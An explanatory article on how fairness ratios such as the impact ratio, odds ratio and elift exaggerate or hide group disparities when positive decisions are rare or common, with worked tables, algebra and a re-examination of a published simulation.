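# How ratio-based fairness measures exaggerate or hide group disparities when positive decisions are rare or very common

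## What do the impact ratio, the odds ratio and elift measure?

Employers, banks and public agencies use software to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a benefit. A fairness audit of such a system compares its decisions for two groups. The protected group is the one whose treatment is in question, usually one that anti-discrimination law covers, such as women or an ethnic minority. The regular group is the comparison group. The auditor counts how many people in each group received the outcome they wanted, called the positive decision, and how many did not, then combines the counts from both groups into a single figure.

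The disparity between groups is very often summarized as a single ratio. Ratios are easy to report and compare with a threshold, but they depend on both how differently the groups fare and how common the positive decision is overall. When hardly anyone gets the job or nearly everyone gets the loan, the overall rate can affect the ratio far more than the difference between groups does. A gap of a few percentage points may then look like gross discrimination, while a much wider gap may look negligible. How this happens depends on which quantities each measure divides.

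### One set of counts, six measures

Take an imaginary employer with 1,000 applicants, 600 from the regular group and 400 from the protected group. The employer selects 260 of them.

| | Selected | Rejected | Total | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular group | 180 | 420 | 600 | 30% |
| Protected group | 80 | 320 | 400 | 20% |
| Everyone | 260 | 740 | 1,000 | 26% |

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the positive decision. The protected group's selection rate is *p* (here 0.20), and the regular group's is *r* (0.30). The overall positive rate, *m*, is the share of all applicants who receive the positive decision (0.26). It is closer to 0.30 than to 0.20 because the regular group is larger. The last measure also requires *q*, the protected group's share of all applicants (0.40).

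| Measure | In words | In symbols | Result here | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | Protected group's selection rate divided by the regular group's | *p* / *r* | 0.67 | 1 |
| Rejection ratio | Protected group's rejection rate divided by the regular group's | (1 − *p*) / (1 − *r*) | 1.14 | 1 |
| Odds ratio | Protected group's odds of selection divided by the regular group's | [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*r* / (1 − *r*)] | 0.58 | 1 |
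| Elift | Protected group's selection rate divided by the overall positive rate | *p* / *m* | 0.77 | 1 |
| Rate difference | Regular group's selection rate minus the protected group's | *r* − *p* | 10 points | 0 |
| Normalized difference | Rate difference divided by the largest one possible | (*r* − *p*) / *d*max | 0.23 | 0 |

The impact ratio is the easiest to interpret. Applicants from the protected group were two thirds as likely to be hired as applicants from the regular group. The rejection ratio describes the same decisions by comparing how often each group was rejected, and protected applicants were 14% more likely to be rejected. Both figures are correct, so a critic of the employer could cite the impact ratio and the employer's lawyer could cite the rejection ratio.

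Odds, unlike chances, divide the number selected by the number rejected, so the protected group's odds are 80 to 320, or 0.25, and the regular group's are 180 to 420, or about 0.43. Reading the resulting odds ratio of 0.58 as "58% as likely to get the job" overstates the disparity, since the true figure is 67%. The odds ratio equals the impact ratio divided by the rejection ratio (0.67 / 1.14 ≈ 0.58), so it is further below 1 than the impact ratio whenever the protected group does worse. According to Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, the odds ratio is popular because logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces coefficients that convert directly into odds ratios.

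Elift compares the protected group's selection rate with the rate for all applicants, including the protected group. This pulls elift towards 1, and more strongly the larger the protected group is. If the selection rates stay at 20% for the protected group and 30% for everyone else, but the protected group makes up 90% of applicants, the overall positive rate falls to 21% and elift rises to 0.95, which looks like near-equality. If the protected group makes up only 10%, elift is 0.69, close to the impact ratio. Neither the impact ratio nor the odds ratio changes between the two cases.

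Elift can also be calculated by dividing the protected group's share of the people selected by its share of the applicants. In the example, the group makes up 40% of the applicants but only 80 of the 260 people selected, about 31%. Dividing the second share by the first gives 0.77 again. Elift therefore also measures under-representation, which is part of its appeal.

The rate difference needs no explanation beyond the subtraction. The normalized difference asks how large that difference could have been, given the number of places and the sizes of the groups. With 260 places, the most lopsided outcome would give all of them to the regular group, whose selection rate would then be 260 out of 600, or 43.3%, against zero for the protected group. The actual gap of 10 points is 23% of that maximum. If there are more places than members of the regular group, the calculation changes, because some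 places must go to the protected group whatever the employer does. With 740 places, for instance, the worst case is that all 260 rejections fall on the 400 protected applicants, for a gap of 65 points. The general formula covers both situations by taking the smaller of two numbers:

*d*max = min( *m* / (1 − *q*), (1 − *m*) / *q* )

Žliobaitė recommends this measure over the ratios; whether an audit should follow that advice depends on matters beyond the formula.

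Of the six, the impact ratio has the most legal weight in the United States. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. However, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law on job discrimination, is moving to withdraw the guidelines that contain the rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The imaginary employer's impact ratio of 0.67 is below the 0.8 threshold. But a threshold for one ratio does not carry over to another. The employer's elift is also below 0.8, but only because of the mix of applicants. In the version with 90% protected applicants, elift is well above 0.8, while the impact ratio is still 0.67.

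### Which way up, and which outcome

Papers differ on which group they put in the numerator of these ratios. From here on, the protected group is always in the numerator. The impact ratio, odds ratio and elift are based on positive decisions, so a value below 1 means the protected group is at a disadvantage. The rejection ratio is based on rejections, so a value above 1 means disadvantage. For the two differences, a value above 0 means disadvantage.

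The ratios are also asymmetric around 1. If the two groups swapped selection rates, the impact ratio would go from 0.67, which is 0.33 below equality, to 1.5, which is 0.5 above it, even though the disparity would be the same size. The rate difference would only change sign.

Published formulas for these measures don't all put the same group in the numerator. Žliobaitė puts the protected group in the numerator of the impact ratio, but the regular group in the numerator of elift and the odds ratio. The survey's list of limiting values gives 0 as maximum discrimination for all three, which is correct only if the protected group is always in the numerator. Inverting the formulas for elift and the odds ratio resolves the conflict.

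A more consequential difference concerns the outcome that authors count. Elift goes back to Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, a paper from the field of data mining, where researchers search large databases for regularities of the form "people with these characteristics tend to get this outcome". The fullest account is in the extended version of 2010 by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*. They started from an existing measure called lift, which divides the frequency of an outcome among people with some characteristic by its frequency among everybody. They then added a context, such as living in a certain city or wanting a loan for a car, and made the comparison only among people who share it. Hence the name "extended lift", or elift:

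elift = (share with the outcome among protected people in the context) / (share with the outcome among all people in the context)

With no context the formula reduces to ordinary lift, and for positive decisions that is the *p* / *m* of the table above.

Elift was designed mainly with bad outcomes in mind. In the original paper's opening example, 25% of all applicants in New York get a bad credit rating but 75% of black applicants there do, so elift is 75/25, or 3. High values suggest discrimination, and the analyst chooses the threshold above which a pattern counts as discriminatory.

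Ruggieri and colleagues saw that the choice of outcome matters a great deal. Their example comes from the German credit dataset, a public file of 1,000 bank account holders with good or bad credit ratings. Among people who wanted to buy a used car and had no checking account, 96.3% had a good rating. Among the women in that context who were not single (a category that in this file takes in divorced, separated and married women), 84.6% did. Elift for the good rating is 0.88, which most readers would take for a modest shortfall. But the same women had a bad rating 15.4% of the time, against 3.7% for everyone in the context, and elift for the bad rating is 4.15. Nothing differs between the two calculations except which column of the table goes into them. (The women number only thirteen, two of them with bad ratings, so the example is good for showing the arithmetic and poor evidence about German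 banks.)

Their remedy was to compute elift for both outcomes and keep the larger value. For a disadvantaged group, that is always the value for the bad outcome, because the group's elift is above 1 for the bad outcome and below 1 for the good one. This makes the search more sensitive, but it also means that the most alarming values tend to occur where bad outcomes are rare.

The meaning of "rare" and "common" therefore depends on which outcome is counted. If an author defines elift on denials and warns that it runs high when the outcome is rare, the warning applies to lenders who approve almost everybody, but repeating it unchanged for a measure of approvals makes it seem to apply to lenders who approve almost nobody. The odds ratio avoids this confusion because switching from selection to rejection only inverts it (0.58 becomes 1.71 in the employer's case). The rate difference also keeps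 its size. Counting rejections changes the impact ratio from 0.67 to 1.14 and elift from 0.77 to 1.08, however, and neither new figure can be calculated from the old one alone.

Later work in the same tradition also started from denials. Hajian (2013), in *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining*, derives a family of measures from one table of denials and approvals, but some of the names differ from those used here. Hajian calls the rejection ratio "selection lift" and the impact ratio a "chance measure", along with elift as the table above defines it. Hajian adds that courts and legislators have not settled on one measure. UK law mostly mentions the rate difference, the European Court of Justice has put more emphasis on the rejection ratio, and US courts mainly refer to the impact ratio. The choice affects which cases look worst. Earlier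 research cited by Hajian ranked patterns of possible discrimination by each measure, and the rankings differed most between the rejection ratio and the impact ratio.

### Two meanings of "base rate"

Discussions of fairness often say that a measure "depends on the base rate", but "base rate" has two meanings. Here it means the overall positive rate, which describes the decisions and is 26% in the example. If the employer had a bigger budget and hired 400 people instead of 260, the rate would rise to 40% without any change in the applicants.

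The other meaning is the share of each group who would do the job well or pay the loan back. These shares may differ between groups, and there is a large debate in the fairness literature about what a decision maker should do when they differ. A lender cannot change these shares by approving more loans, and the counts of approvals and rejections do not reveal them.

Ruggieri and colleagues used separate datasets for decisions and outcomes. They treated the German credit file as a record of decisions to grant or refuse credit. A second file, of 827 cases from a bank, records whether clients who already had a loan repaid it without problems. Among clients without a credit card who lived in high-crime districts and had loans of 30 to 42 months, those over 56 had repayment problems at 6.17 times the average rate, though this pattern is based on only a handful of people. The 6.17 is an elift,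 but it doesn't measure how the bank treated anyone, and the researchers note that this file contains no discriminatory decisions to discover. They worried that a bank that noticed the pattern might start refusing such loans to older people as a group, which economists call statistical discrimination.

### The missing reasons

All six measures use the same few counts, which don't show why the rates differ. Suppose the imaginary employer was filling two kinds of job, and selected 35% of applicants from each group for the first kind and 5% from each group for the second.

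| | First job: selected / applied | Second job: selected / applied | Both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular group | 175 / 500 | 5 / 100 | 180 / 600 |
| Protected group | 70 / 200 | 10 / 200 | 80 / 400 |

Within each job, the impact ratio is exactly 1. The totals are the same as in the original table, so every measure computed from them is unchanged, including the failing impact ratio of 0.67. The whole gap arises because half of the protected group applied for the job with few openings, compared with a sixth of the regular group.

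This may clear the employer if the applicants chose freely which job to apply for. But if recruiters steered protected applicants towards the second job, an audit should find that steering, and splitting the figures by job would hide it. Žliobaitė therefore advises analysts to divide people into segments with similar qualifications before applying any of these measures, and says they must justify their choice of segments with sound arguments.

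The opposite error is also possible. Ruggieri and colleagues point out that an analyst may find no gap between men and women in a bank's lending as a whole, even though older women find it extremely hard to get a car loan. An impact ratio of 1 for the whole bank would be correct but would not reveal those women's difficulty. Ruggieri and colleagues searched many contexts for such hidden disparities.

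## Why does the same percentage-point gap give such different ratios?

Suppose three employers each have 1,000 applicants from the protected group and 1,000 from the regular group. One hires almost nobody, another hires half of its applicants, and the third hires nearly everyone. At all three, the protected group's selection rate is two percentage points lower than the regular group's, so each employer hires 20 fewer people from the protected group.

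| | Few selected | Half selected | Nearly all selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group selected | 10 (1%) | 490 (49%) | 970 (97%) |
| Regular group selected | 30 (3%) | 510 (51%) | 990 (99%) |
| Overall positive rate | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| Rate difference | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Elift | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Odds ratio | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
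| Rejection ratio | 1.02 | 1.04 | 3.00 |
| Normalized difference | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The four-fifths rule flags only the employer that hires almost nobody. The odds ratio is the same for that employer and the one that hires nearly everyone, but the rejection ratio makes the one that hires nearly everyone look by far the worst. The normalized difference also varies, because it divides the gap by the largest possible gap, which is 4 points for these two employers and 100 points for the one that hires half its applicants.

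### What each measure divides the gap by

Each ratio's distance from 1 equals the percentage-point gap divided by another quantity, and that divisor explains the patterns in the table. As before, *p* is the protected group's selection rate, *r* is the regular group's, *m* is the overall positive rate and *q* is the protected group's share of applicants. The gap is the rate difference, *d* = *r* − *p*.

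For the impact ratio, replace *p* with *r* − *d*:

impact ratio = *p* / *r* = (*r* − *d*) / *r* = 1 − *d* / *r*

The impact ratio falls short of 1 by the gap divided by the regular group's selection rate, *r*. For a two-point gap, this shortfall is 0.02 / 0.03, or 0.67, when *r* is 3%, but only 0.02 / 0.51, or 0.04, when *r* is 51%. Higher rates reduce the shortfall only slightly more, because *r* can at most double from about 50% to 100%. The ratio is therefore far from 1 only when selection rates are low. A two-point gap fails the four-fifths rule if 0.02 / *r* is more than 0.2, which happens when *r* is below 10%. If the groups are equal in size, this corresponds to an overall positive rate below 9%.

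Elift has the overall positive rate as its divisor. That rate is a weighted average of the two groups' rates:

*m* = *qp* + (1 − *q*)*r*

Putting *p* + *d* in place of *r* gives *m* = *p* + (1 − *q*)*d*, so *p* = *m* − (1 − *q*)*d*, and

elift = *p* / *m* = 1 − (1 − *q*)*d* / *m*

Elift divides a group's selection rate by the overall rate. When the two groups are the same size, the overall rate is midway between their rates, so the lower rate falls short of it by half the gap. With a gap of 2 percentage points, the lower group's elift is therefore below 1 by 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5 when 2% of people are selected overall, and by about 0.01 when nearly everyone is. Elift follows the same pattern as the impact ratio, but less strongly.

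The rejection ratio is the mirror image:

rejection ratio = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *r*) = (1 − *r* + *d*) / (1 − *r*) = 1 + *d* / (1 − *r*)

The ratio of the two groups' rejection rates equals 1 plus the gap divided by the regular group's rejection rate, which is tiny when nearly everyone is selected. If that rate is 1%, a gap of 2 percentage points gives a ratio of 1 + 0.02 / 0.01 = 3.

For the odds ratio, multiply out the fractions and subtract from 1:

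1 − odds ratio = 1 − *p*(1 − *r*) / [*r*(1 − *p*)]

= [*r*(1 − *p*) − *p*(1 − *r*)] / [*r*(1 − *p*)]

= *d* / [*r*(1 − *p*)]

The divisor is now the regular group's selection rate times the protected group's rejection rate. This product is small if either factor is small, which is why the odds ratio moves away from 1 when selection rates are very low or very high. The product is 0.03 × 0.99 for the employer that hires almost nobody and 0.99 × 0.03 for the one that hires nearly everyone, so their odds ratios are identical. At selection rates of 49% and 51%, it is 0.51 × 0.51, the largest value possible with a two-point gap, so the odds ratio can't get closer to 1 than about 0.92.

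The same ratio can also correspond to very different gaps. *What’s the Risk*, an article on medical statistics, compares a study with risks of 0.2% and 0.1% to one with risks of 90% and 45%. Both have a ratio of 2, but the gaps are 0.1 and 45 percentage points. We also can't tell from the ratio alone whether a threefold difference between 1% and 3% is a serious harm.

Real data contain cases like the right-hand column of the table. Schield, in *Statistical Literacy*, compares the survival of black and white infants in the United States in 1983 and 1997. The black survival rate divided by the white one rose from 0.990 to 0.992, so on that measure the disparity was negligible and shrinking. Over the same years the ratio of the death rates rose from 2.0 to 2.4. Both ratios come from the same births. (Such ratios can also shift when only a cut-off moves, which is a separate problem.)

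The choice of divisor also determines which cases an investigator sees. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012), in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, searched the German credit file for contexts in which a protected group did badly, and listed the 1,000 worst by each measure. The list based on the impact ratio included a context with a rejection ratio of only 1.24 but left out one with a rejection ratio of 7.77.

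A little algebra shows what the missing context must have looked like. The cut-off for the impact-ratio list was 0.746, so its impact ratio was at least that high. If *x* is the regular group's rejection rate, the protected group's is 7.77*x*, and

(1 − 7.77*x*) / (1 − *x*) ≥ 0.746

which holds only if *x* is at most about 3.6%. The protected group's rejection rate was then at most 28%. Nearly everyone in the regular group had the good rating, and under those conditions even a gap of more than 20 points can leave the impact ratio looking unremarkable.

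### The odds ratio at the two ends

At the low end of the table the odds ratio and the impact ratio are both 0.33. At the high end the odds ratio is again 0.33, which is 1 divided by the rejection ratio of 3. Both matches follow from the fact that the odds ratio is the impact ratio divided by the rejection ratio:

odds ratio = (*p* / *r*) × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *p*)

When positive decisions are rare, *p* and *r* are both close to 0 and the second fraction is close to 1, so the odds ratio is close to the impact ratio. Rosendaal and Reitsma (2006), in *Authors' Reply*, use the same identity to explain why medical researchers can read an odds ratio as a ratio of risks when a disease is rare. The teaching article *Key Measures in Epidemiology* gives an example with risks of 1% and 0.1%, where the ratio of risks is 10 and the odds ratio is 10.1.

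The size of the error can be worked out too. Because the protected group does worse, 1 − *p* lies between 1 − *r* and 1. The second fraction therefore lies between 1 − *r* and 1 as well, so the odds ratio is below the impact ratio by a proportion of at most *r*. With a regular group's rate of 3%, the two figures can differ by no more than 3%. (Unrounded, they are 0.327 and 0.333.)

When positive decisions are common, the first fraction approaches 1. Since *r* is at most 1, *p* / *r* lies between *p* and 1. The odds ratio is therefore smaller than the inverse of the rejection ratio by a proportion of at most 1 − *p*, which is again 3% for the employer that hires nearly everyone. At this end, the odds ratio effectively compares rejection rates. It would be wrong to read 0.33 here as "a third as likely to be hired", since protected applicants were 98% as likely to be hired.

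Pedreschi and colleagues agree with this, although they seem to say the opposite when they write that the odds ratio approximates the "risk ratio" if the protected group's rate is near 0. Their rates are shares of people denied, so their risk ratio is the rejection ratio, their odds ratio is the inverse of the one used here, and a rate near 0 corresponds to the high end of the table.

When rates are not close to 0% or 100%, the odds ratio differs from both the ratio of positive rates and the ratio of negative rates. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* (Gallis and Turner, 2019) describes a trial of a rapid test meant to reduce antibiotic use. In the group with the test, 64% took antibiotics, compared with 78% in the other group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.82, an 18% reduction, but the odds ratio is 0.50, which a careless reader would report as a 50% reduction. The two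 figures differ because the odds ratio also depends on the shares who did not take antibiotics, 36% and 22%. It equals 0.82 divided by the ratio of those shares, 1.64.

Gallis and Turner give the usual rule of thumb that the odds ratio is close to the ratio of rates when the outcome affects fewer than about 10% of the comparison group. The algebra suggests a stricter condition, that the higher of the two rates has to be low. In another of their examples, 14% of a comparison group reported safe sexual behaviour, not far above the 10% mark, but the rate among Ebola survivors was 2.71 times as high, well over a third. The odds ratio was 3.67, which is 35% too large if read as a ratio of rates.

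Elift is always closer to 1 than the impact ratio, and the odds ratio further away. Vu, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *The index lift in data mining …*, show this ordering and give a formula for converting elift into the impact ratio. In the notation used here it is

impact ratio = (1 − *q*) × elift / (1 − *q* × elift)

With groups of equal size, an elift of 0.50 gives an impact ratio of 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33, as in the table. An auditor can therefore recover the impact ratio from a published elift if the report also gives the protected group's share of applicants.

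### How low can each ratio go?

So far the gap has been fixed at two points, but an employer could instead discriminate as heavily as the number of places allows. In *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, Žliobaitė (2015) describes this worst case as a queue in which every member of the regular group stands ahead of every member of the protected group. Žliobaitė compares it to a (supposedly fictional) evacuation of the Titanic, where third-class passengers board the lifeboats only after everyone in first class has a seat. Žliobaitė uses the queue to find the largest possible rate difference, the *d*max of the normalized difference. The queue also gives the lowest possible value of each ratio.

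Start again from the weighted average, *m* = *qp* + (1 − *q*)*r*, and solve it for the protected group's rate:

*p* = [*m* − (1 − *q*)*r*] / *q*

Dividing both sides by *r* gives the impact ratio:

*p* / *r* = [*m* / *r* − (1 − *q*)] / *q*

The number of places and the group sizes are fixed, so only *r* can vary. As *r* rises, *m* / *r* and the impact ratio both fall. The impact ratio is therefore lowest when *r* is as high as possible, and there are two cases.

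If *m* is at most 1 − *q*, there are no more places than members of the regular group. The regular group can take every place, in which case *p* and the impact ratio are both 0.

If *m* is more than 1 − *q*, the regular group runs out of people before the employer runs out of places. Then *r* can go no higher than 1, and the remaining places have to go to the protected group:

lowest impact ratio = [*m* − (1 − *q*)] / *q*

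Suppose 100 applicants are split equally between the regular and protected groups, and 80 are selected. Even if all 50 applicants in the regular group are selected, the other 30 places go to the protected group, giving it a selection rate of 30 out of 50. The impact ratio therefore cannot be lower than 0.60.

The four-fifths rule becomes impossible to fail once this minimum reaches 0.8. In hiring research such as *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), a ratio below 0.80 fails, so a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes. Failure therefore requires

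[*m* − (1 − *q*)] / *q* < 0.8

*m* − 1 + *q* < 0.8*q*

*m* < 1 − 0.2*q*

If the two groups are the same size, an employer, lender or agency that approves at least 90% of people cannot fail the rule, even if everyone it rejects is in the protected group.

The same limit follows from counting rejections. The regular group's selection rate cannot exceed 100%, so an impact ratio below 0.8 requires a protected selection rate below 80%, which means rejecting more than a fifth of the protected group. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each group and rejects 190 people in total. Even if all 190 are protected applicants, the impact ratio is 0.81.

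The overall positive rate at which a failing ratio becomes impossible is higher when the protected group is small, because a few rejections then make up a larger share of the group. That rate is 98% when the group makes up 10% of applicants and 82% when it makes up 90%.

The rule allows wide gaps even well below the limit. At an impact ratio of exactly 0.8, *p* is 0.8*r*, so *m* = (1 − 0.2*q*)*r*, and the gap is 0.2*r*, or 0.2*m* / (1 − 0.2*q*). The table below gives this gap for equal groups and the worst values each ratio can take.

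| Overall positive rate | Gap at which the impact ratio is 0.8 | Widest possible gap | Lowest impact ratio | Lowest elift | Lowest odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 points | 4 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 11.1 points | 100 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 17.8 points | 40 points | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 20 points | 20 points | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 98% | Out of reach | 4 points | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0 |

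An employer that selects 2% of applicants fails if the gap between groups is wider than about half a percentage point, while one that selects 80% can pass with a gap of 17 points.

Elift's limits come from the same worst case. It is 0 when *m* is at most 1 − *q*. Above that, dividing the protected group's lowest possible rate by *m* gives

lowest elift = [*m* − (1 − *q*)] / (*qm*)

*Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules* (Shaikh, McNicholas and colleagues, 2013) gives the same expression as a lower limit on lift, the data-mining measure from which elift comes. Elift also has an upper limit, the smaller of 1 / *m* and 1 / *q*. It cannot exceed 1 / *m* because the protected group's selection rate cannot exceed 1, and it cannot exceed 1 / *q* because the group cannot receive more than all the places. If the groups are the same size and the employer selects 98% of applicants,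 elift must lie between 0.98 and 1.02, whichever applicants are selected.

Shaikh and colleagues warn that a lift value means little without its limits. In their example, two patterns both have a lift of 1.95. One pattern's lift can be at most 2, so its association is nearly as strong as it could be, while the other's can be as high as 10.

If an auditor applied the 0.8 threshold to elift, failure would become impossible sooner than it does for the impact ratio:

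[*m* − (1 − *q*)] / (*qm*) < 0.8

*m* − 1 + *q* < 0.8*qm*

*m* < (1 − *q*) / (1 − 0.8*q*)

The limit is 83% for groups of equal size and drops steeply as the protected group's share grows. If 90% of applicants belong to the protected group, the limit is 36%. An employer could then hire every applicant outside the protected group and only 29% of those in it, and elift would still be 0.80, while the impact ratio would be 0.29.

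The odds ratio has no such floor. Once the fractions are multiplied out, its numerator is *p*(1 − *r*). The worst case makes *p* equal to 0 when places are scarce and *r* equal to 1 when they are plentiful, so the odds ratio can be 0 at any overall positive rate between 0% and 100%. This agrees with Shaikh and colleagues' result that Yule's Q, a version of the odds ratio rescaled to run from −1 to 1, can take any value in its range unless the analyst discards patterns below some minimum frequency.

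Žliobaitė's survey lists a value of 0 for all three ratios when one group receives all the positive decisions and the other all the negative ones. This can happen only if the number of places exactly matches the size of the favoured group. With more places, only the odds ratio can still reach 0.

A single rejection can also be enough to bring the odds ratio to 0. If the employer that hires nearly everyone rejected just one of its 2,000 applicants, and that person belonged to the protected group, the odds ratio would be 0, while the impact ratio would be 0.999.

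## What did the simulation behind the warning find, and does it hold up?

In machine learning, the warning about ratios goes back to a computer experiment in Žliobaitė's 2015 survey, later published as a journal article in 2017. The previous section held the gap between two groups fixed and showed how the ratios change. The experiment instead starts from artificial data with a known amount of discrimination and checks how well each measure recovers that amount, so its results depend on how it defines discrimination.

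### Building discrimination into artificial data

For each data set, Žliobaitė generates 10,000 people and gives each a random score between 0 and 1. Group membership is also random, so at this stage the scores are unrelated to group and the data contain no discrimination.

Total discrimination, or 100%, is the worst-case queue from the previous section, with the whole regular group in front. At 50%, half of the people stand in that order and the other half are a random mix. To produce a level *k* between these extremes, the procedure picks a share *k* of the people at random and ranks them by score. It then reassigns the group labels within this subset, so that the regular group gets the highest scores and the protected group gets the lowest. Finally, the people with the highest scores in the whole data set receive the positive decision, up to whatever overall positive rate the experiment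 calls for. (The survey's symbol for the level is *d*, which here already stands for the rate difference.)

Žliobaitė varied the protected group's share, the overall positive rate and the level of discrimination, which ran from −100% to 100%. Negative levels favour the protected group. The survey plots each measure's average over 100 runs per setting against the level of discrimination built into the data. A perfect measure would follow the diagonal in every plot.

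### The results and the advice

The normalized difference followed the diagonal. The plain rate difference moved in the right direction, but its size depended heavily on the positive rate and the mix of groups. When 90% of people were in the protected group and 90% of all people received the positive decision, the built-in discrimination could be close to total while the rate difference stayed near zero. Mutual information, which measures how much a person's group helps predict the decision, had the same weakness, and it cannot show which group is worse off.

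Žliobaitė found the impact ratio and the odds ratio very sensitive to imbalance between the groups and between positive and negative decisions. Elift was steadier, but it deviated from the diagonal when the positive rate was 10% or 90%. In the plot with 10% positive decisions and a 90% protected group, according to the survey, all the ratios indicate high discrimination when the data contain almost none.

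In the survey, Žliobaitė also objects that ratios are asymmetric around 1. She concludes that they "may easily be misleading" and advises against them. She recommends the normalized difference instead, or the plain rate difference if the groups and the decisions are both close to balanced.

### What the impact ratio should have been

We can work out the expected results without running the simulation. People outside the sorted subset are a random mix, so both groups have a selection rate of *m* there, the overall positive rate. Inside the subset, the regular group comes first. If *m* is at most 1 − *q*, where *q* is the protected group's share, the regular group takes every place in the subset. Its selection rate there is *m* / (1 − *q*), and the protected group's is zero. A share *k* of each group is in the subset, so over the whole data set

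*p* = (1 − *k*)*m*

*r* = (1 − *k*)*m* + *km* / (1 − *q*)

Dividing the first by the second gives

impact ratio = (1 − *k*) / [1 − *k* + *k* / (1 − *q*)]

As long as there are no more places than members of the regular group, the overall positive rate cancels out, and the impact ratio in this experiment depends only on the level of discrimination and the mix of groups.

Scarone, Viola and colleagues (2024) derive an equivalent formula in a different way in *A Principled Approach for a New Bias Measure*. In their example, a company has 600 applicants, 150 of them women, and hires 200 people. At equal hiring rates, 50 of those hired would be women, but only 40 are, which they count as a bias of 20%. The impact ratio is 0.75, which the formula above also gives for *k* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.25.

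When *m* is more than 1 − *q*, everyone from the regular group in the sorted subset gets a place, and the protected group gets what is left:

*p* = (1 − *k*)*m* + *k*(*m* − 1 + *q*) / *q*

*r* = (1 − *k*)*m* + *k*

Now the positive rate no longer cancels. The table gives the expected impact ratio when the built-in discrimination is 10%.

| Protected group's share | 10% positive | 50% positive | 90% positive |
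|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

With 10,000 people and 100 runs, the simulated averages should lie within a few hundredths of these values.

The survey's striking plot corresponds to the 0.47 in the bottom left corner. That low ratio depends on group sizes as well as on positive decisions being rare. If the positive rate stays at 10% but the groups are the same size, the impact ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. Lowering the positive rate to 1% doesn't change these results. The ratio is still 0.47 when the protected group makes up 90% of people and 0.82 when the groups are equal in size.

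The impact ratio stays the same in the simulation because the gap and the regular group's selection rate shrink in the same proportion. With equal groups and 10% discrimination, the gap is 10 points when half of all people are selected but only 0.4 points when 2% are. In the earlier example of three employers, the gap was fixed at two points, so the ratio was 0.33 at one end and 0.96 in the middle. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rarity by itself inflates the impact ratio. That conclusion comes from the algebra, and it applies if you think a gap of a given number of percentage points is equally serious at every positive rate.

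The mix of groups has a large effect on which cases fail the four-fifths rule. Setting the impact ratio to 0.8 and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (1 − *q*) / (5 − *q*)

provided that *m* is at most 1 − *q*. An employer fails once the built-in discrimination exceeds 2.4% if the protected group makes up 90% of applicants, 11% if the groups are equal, and 18% if the protected group makes up 10%.

The experiment more strongly supports the opposite warning, that the impact ratio can hide discrimination when positive decisions are common. With equal groups and discrimination held at 10%, the ratio rises from 0.82 to 0.98 as the positive rate rises from 50% to 90%.

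### Was there "almost no discrimination"?

At a level of 10% in the striking plot, there are 1,000 places for 9,000 people in the protected group and 1,000 in the regular group. Without discrimination, the protected group would get about 900 places and the regular group about 100.

The procedure now sorts 1,000 people, about 900 protected and 100 regular. About 100 of the places go to this subset, all to its regular members. The other 900 places are split in proportion to group size, 810 to the protected group and 90 to the regular group.

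| | Places without discrimination | Places at 10% discrimination | Selection rate at 10% discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group (9,000) | 900 | 810 | 9% |
| Regular group (1,000) | 100 | 190 | 19% |

The protected group has lost 90 places, a tenth of what it would have had, and the regular group has gained them, nearly doubling its total. The built-in level of 10% measures the protected group's loss, while the impact ratio of 0.47 also reflects the regular group's gain. A member of the regular group is more than twice as likely to be selected, with a gap of ten percentage points, and few auditors would call that almost no discrimination.

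So the low ratio fairly describes the two selection rates. It would mislead only a reader who took it to mean that the protected group had lost half its places. A comparison group this small can also occur in practice, because the four-fifths rule compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, and that group may be small.

The unequal group sizes also explain most of the asymmetry. If the same procedure favours the protected group by 10%, the regular group loses 10 of its 100 places and the protected group goes from 900 to 910, which gives an impact ratio of 1.12. If the only asymmetry were the usual one of ratios around 1, the result would be 2.11, the reciprocal of 0.47.

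### The inverted formulas

The survey's printed formulas for elift and the odds ratio have the regular group in the numerator, which changes the conclusion for elift.

With the protected group in the numerator, elift in the striking plot is

*p* / *m* = 1 − *k*

This is a straight line that falls from 1 to 0 as discrimination rises from 0% to 100%, which is what the survey wants from a measure. At a level of 10%, elift is 0.90. With the regular group in the numerator, the result is

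*r* / *m* = 1 + *kq* / (1 − *q*)

which for a 90% protected group is 1 + 9*k*. It reaches 1.9 at a level of 10% and 10 at total discrimination.

Žliobaitė remarks that all the ratios grow very fast in this plot, which fits only the second version. The objection to elift at low positive rates therefore depends on a formula that contradicts the survey's own table of limits. With the protected group in the numerator, elift exactly recovers the built-in discrimination, apart from random variation, whenever *m* is at most 1 − *q*.

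The survey's claim that elift may greatly exaggerate discrimination at a positive rate of 90%, as well as at 10%, is also doubtful. When the groups are the same size, 90% of decisions are positive and discrimination against the protected group is total, elift is 0.89 in one version and 1.11 in the other. Both values are close to 1, so elift hides the discrimination.

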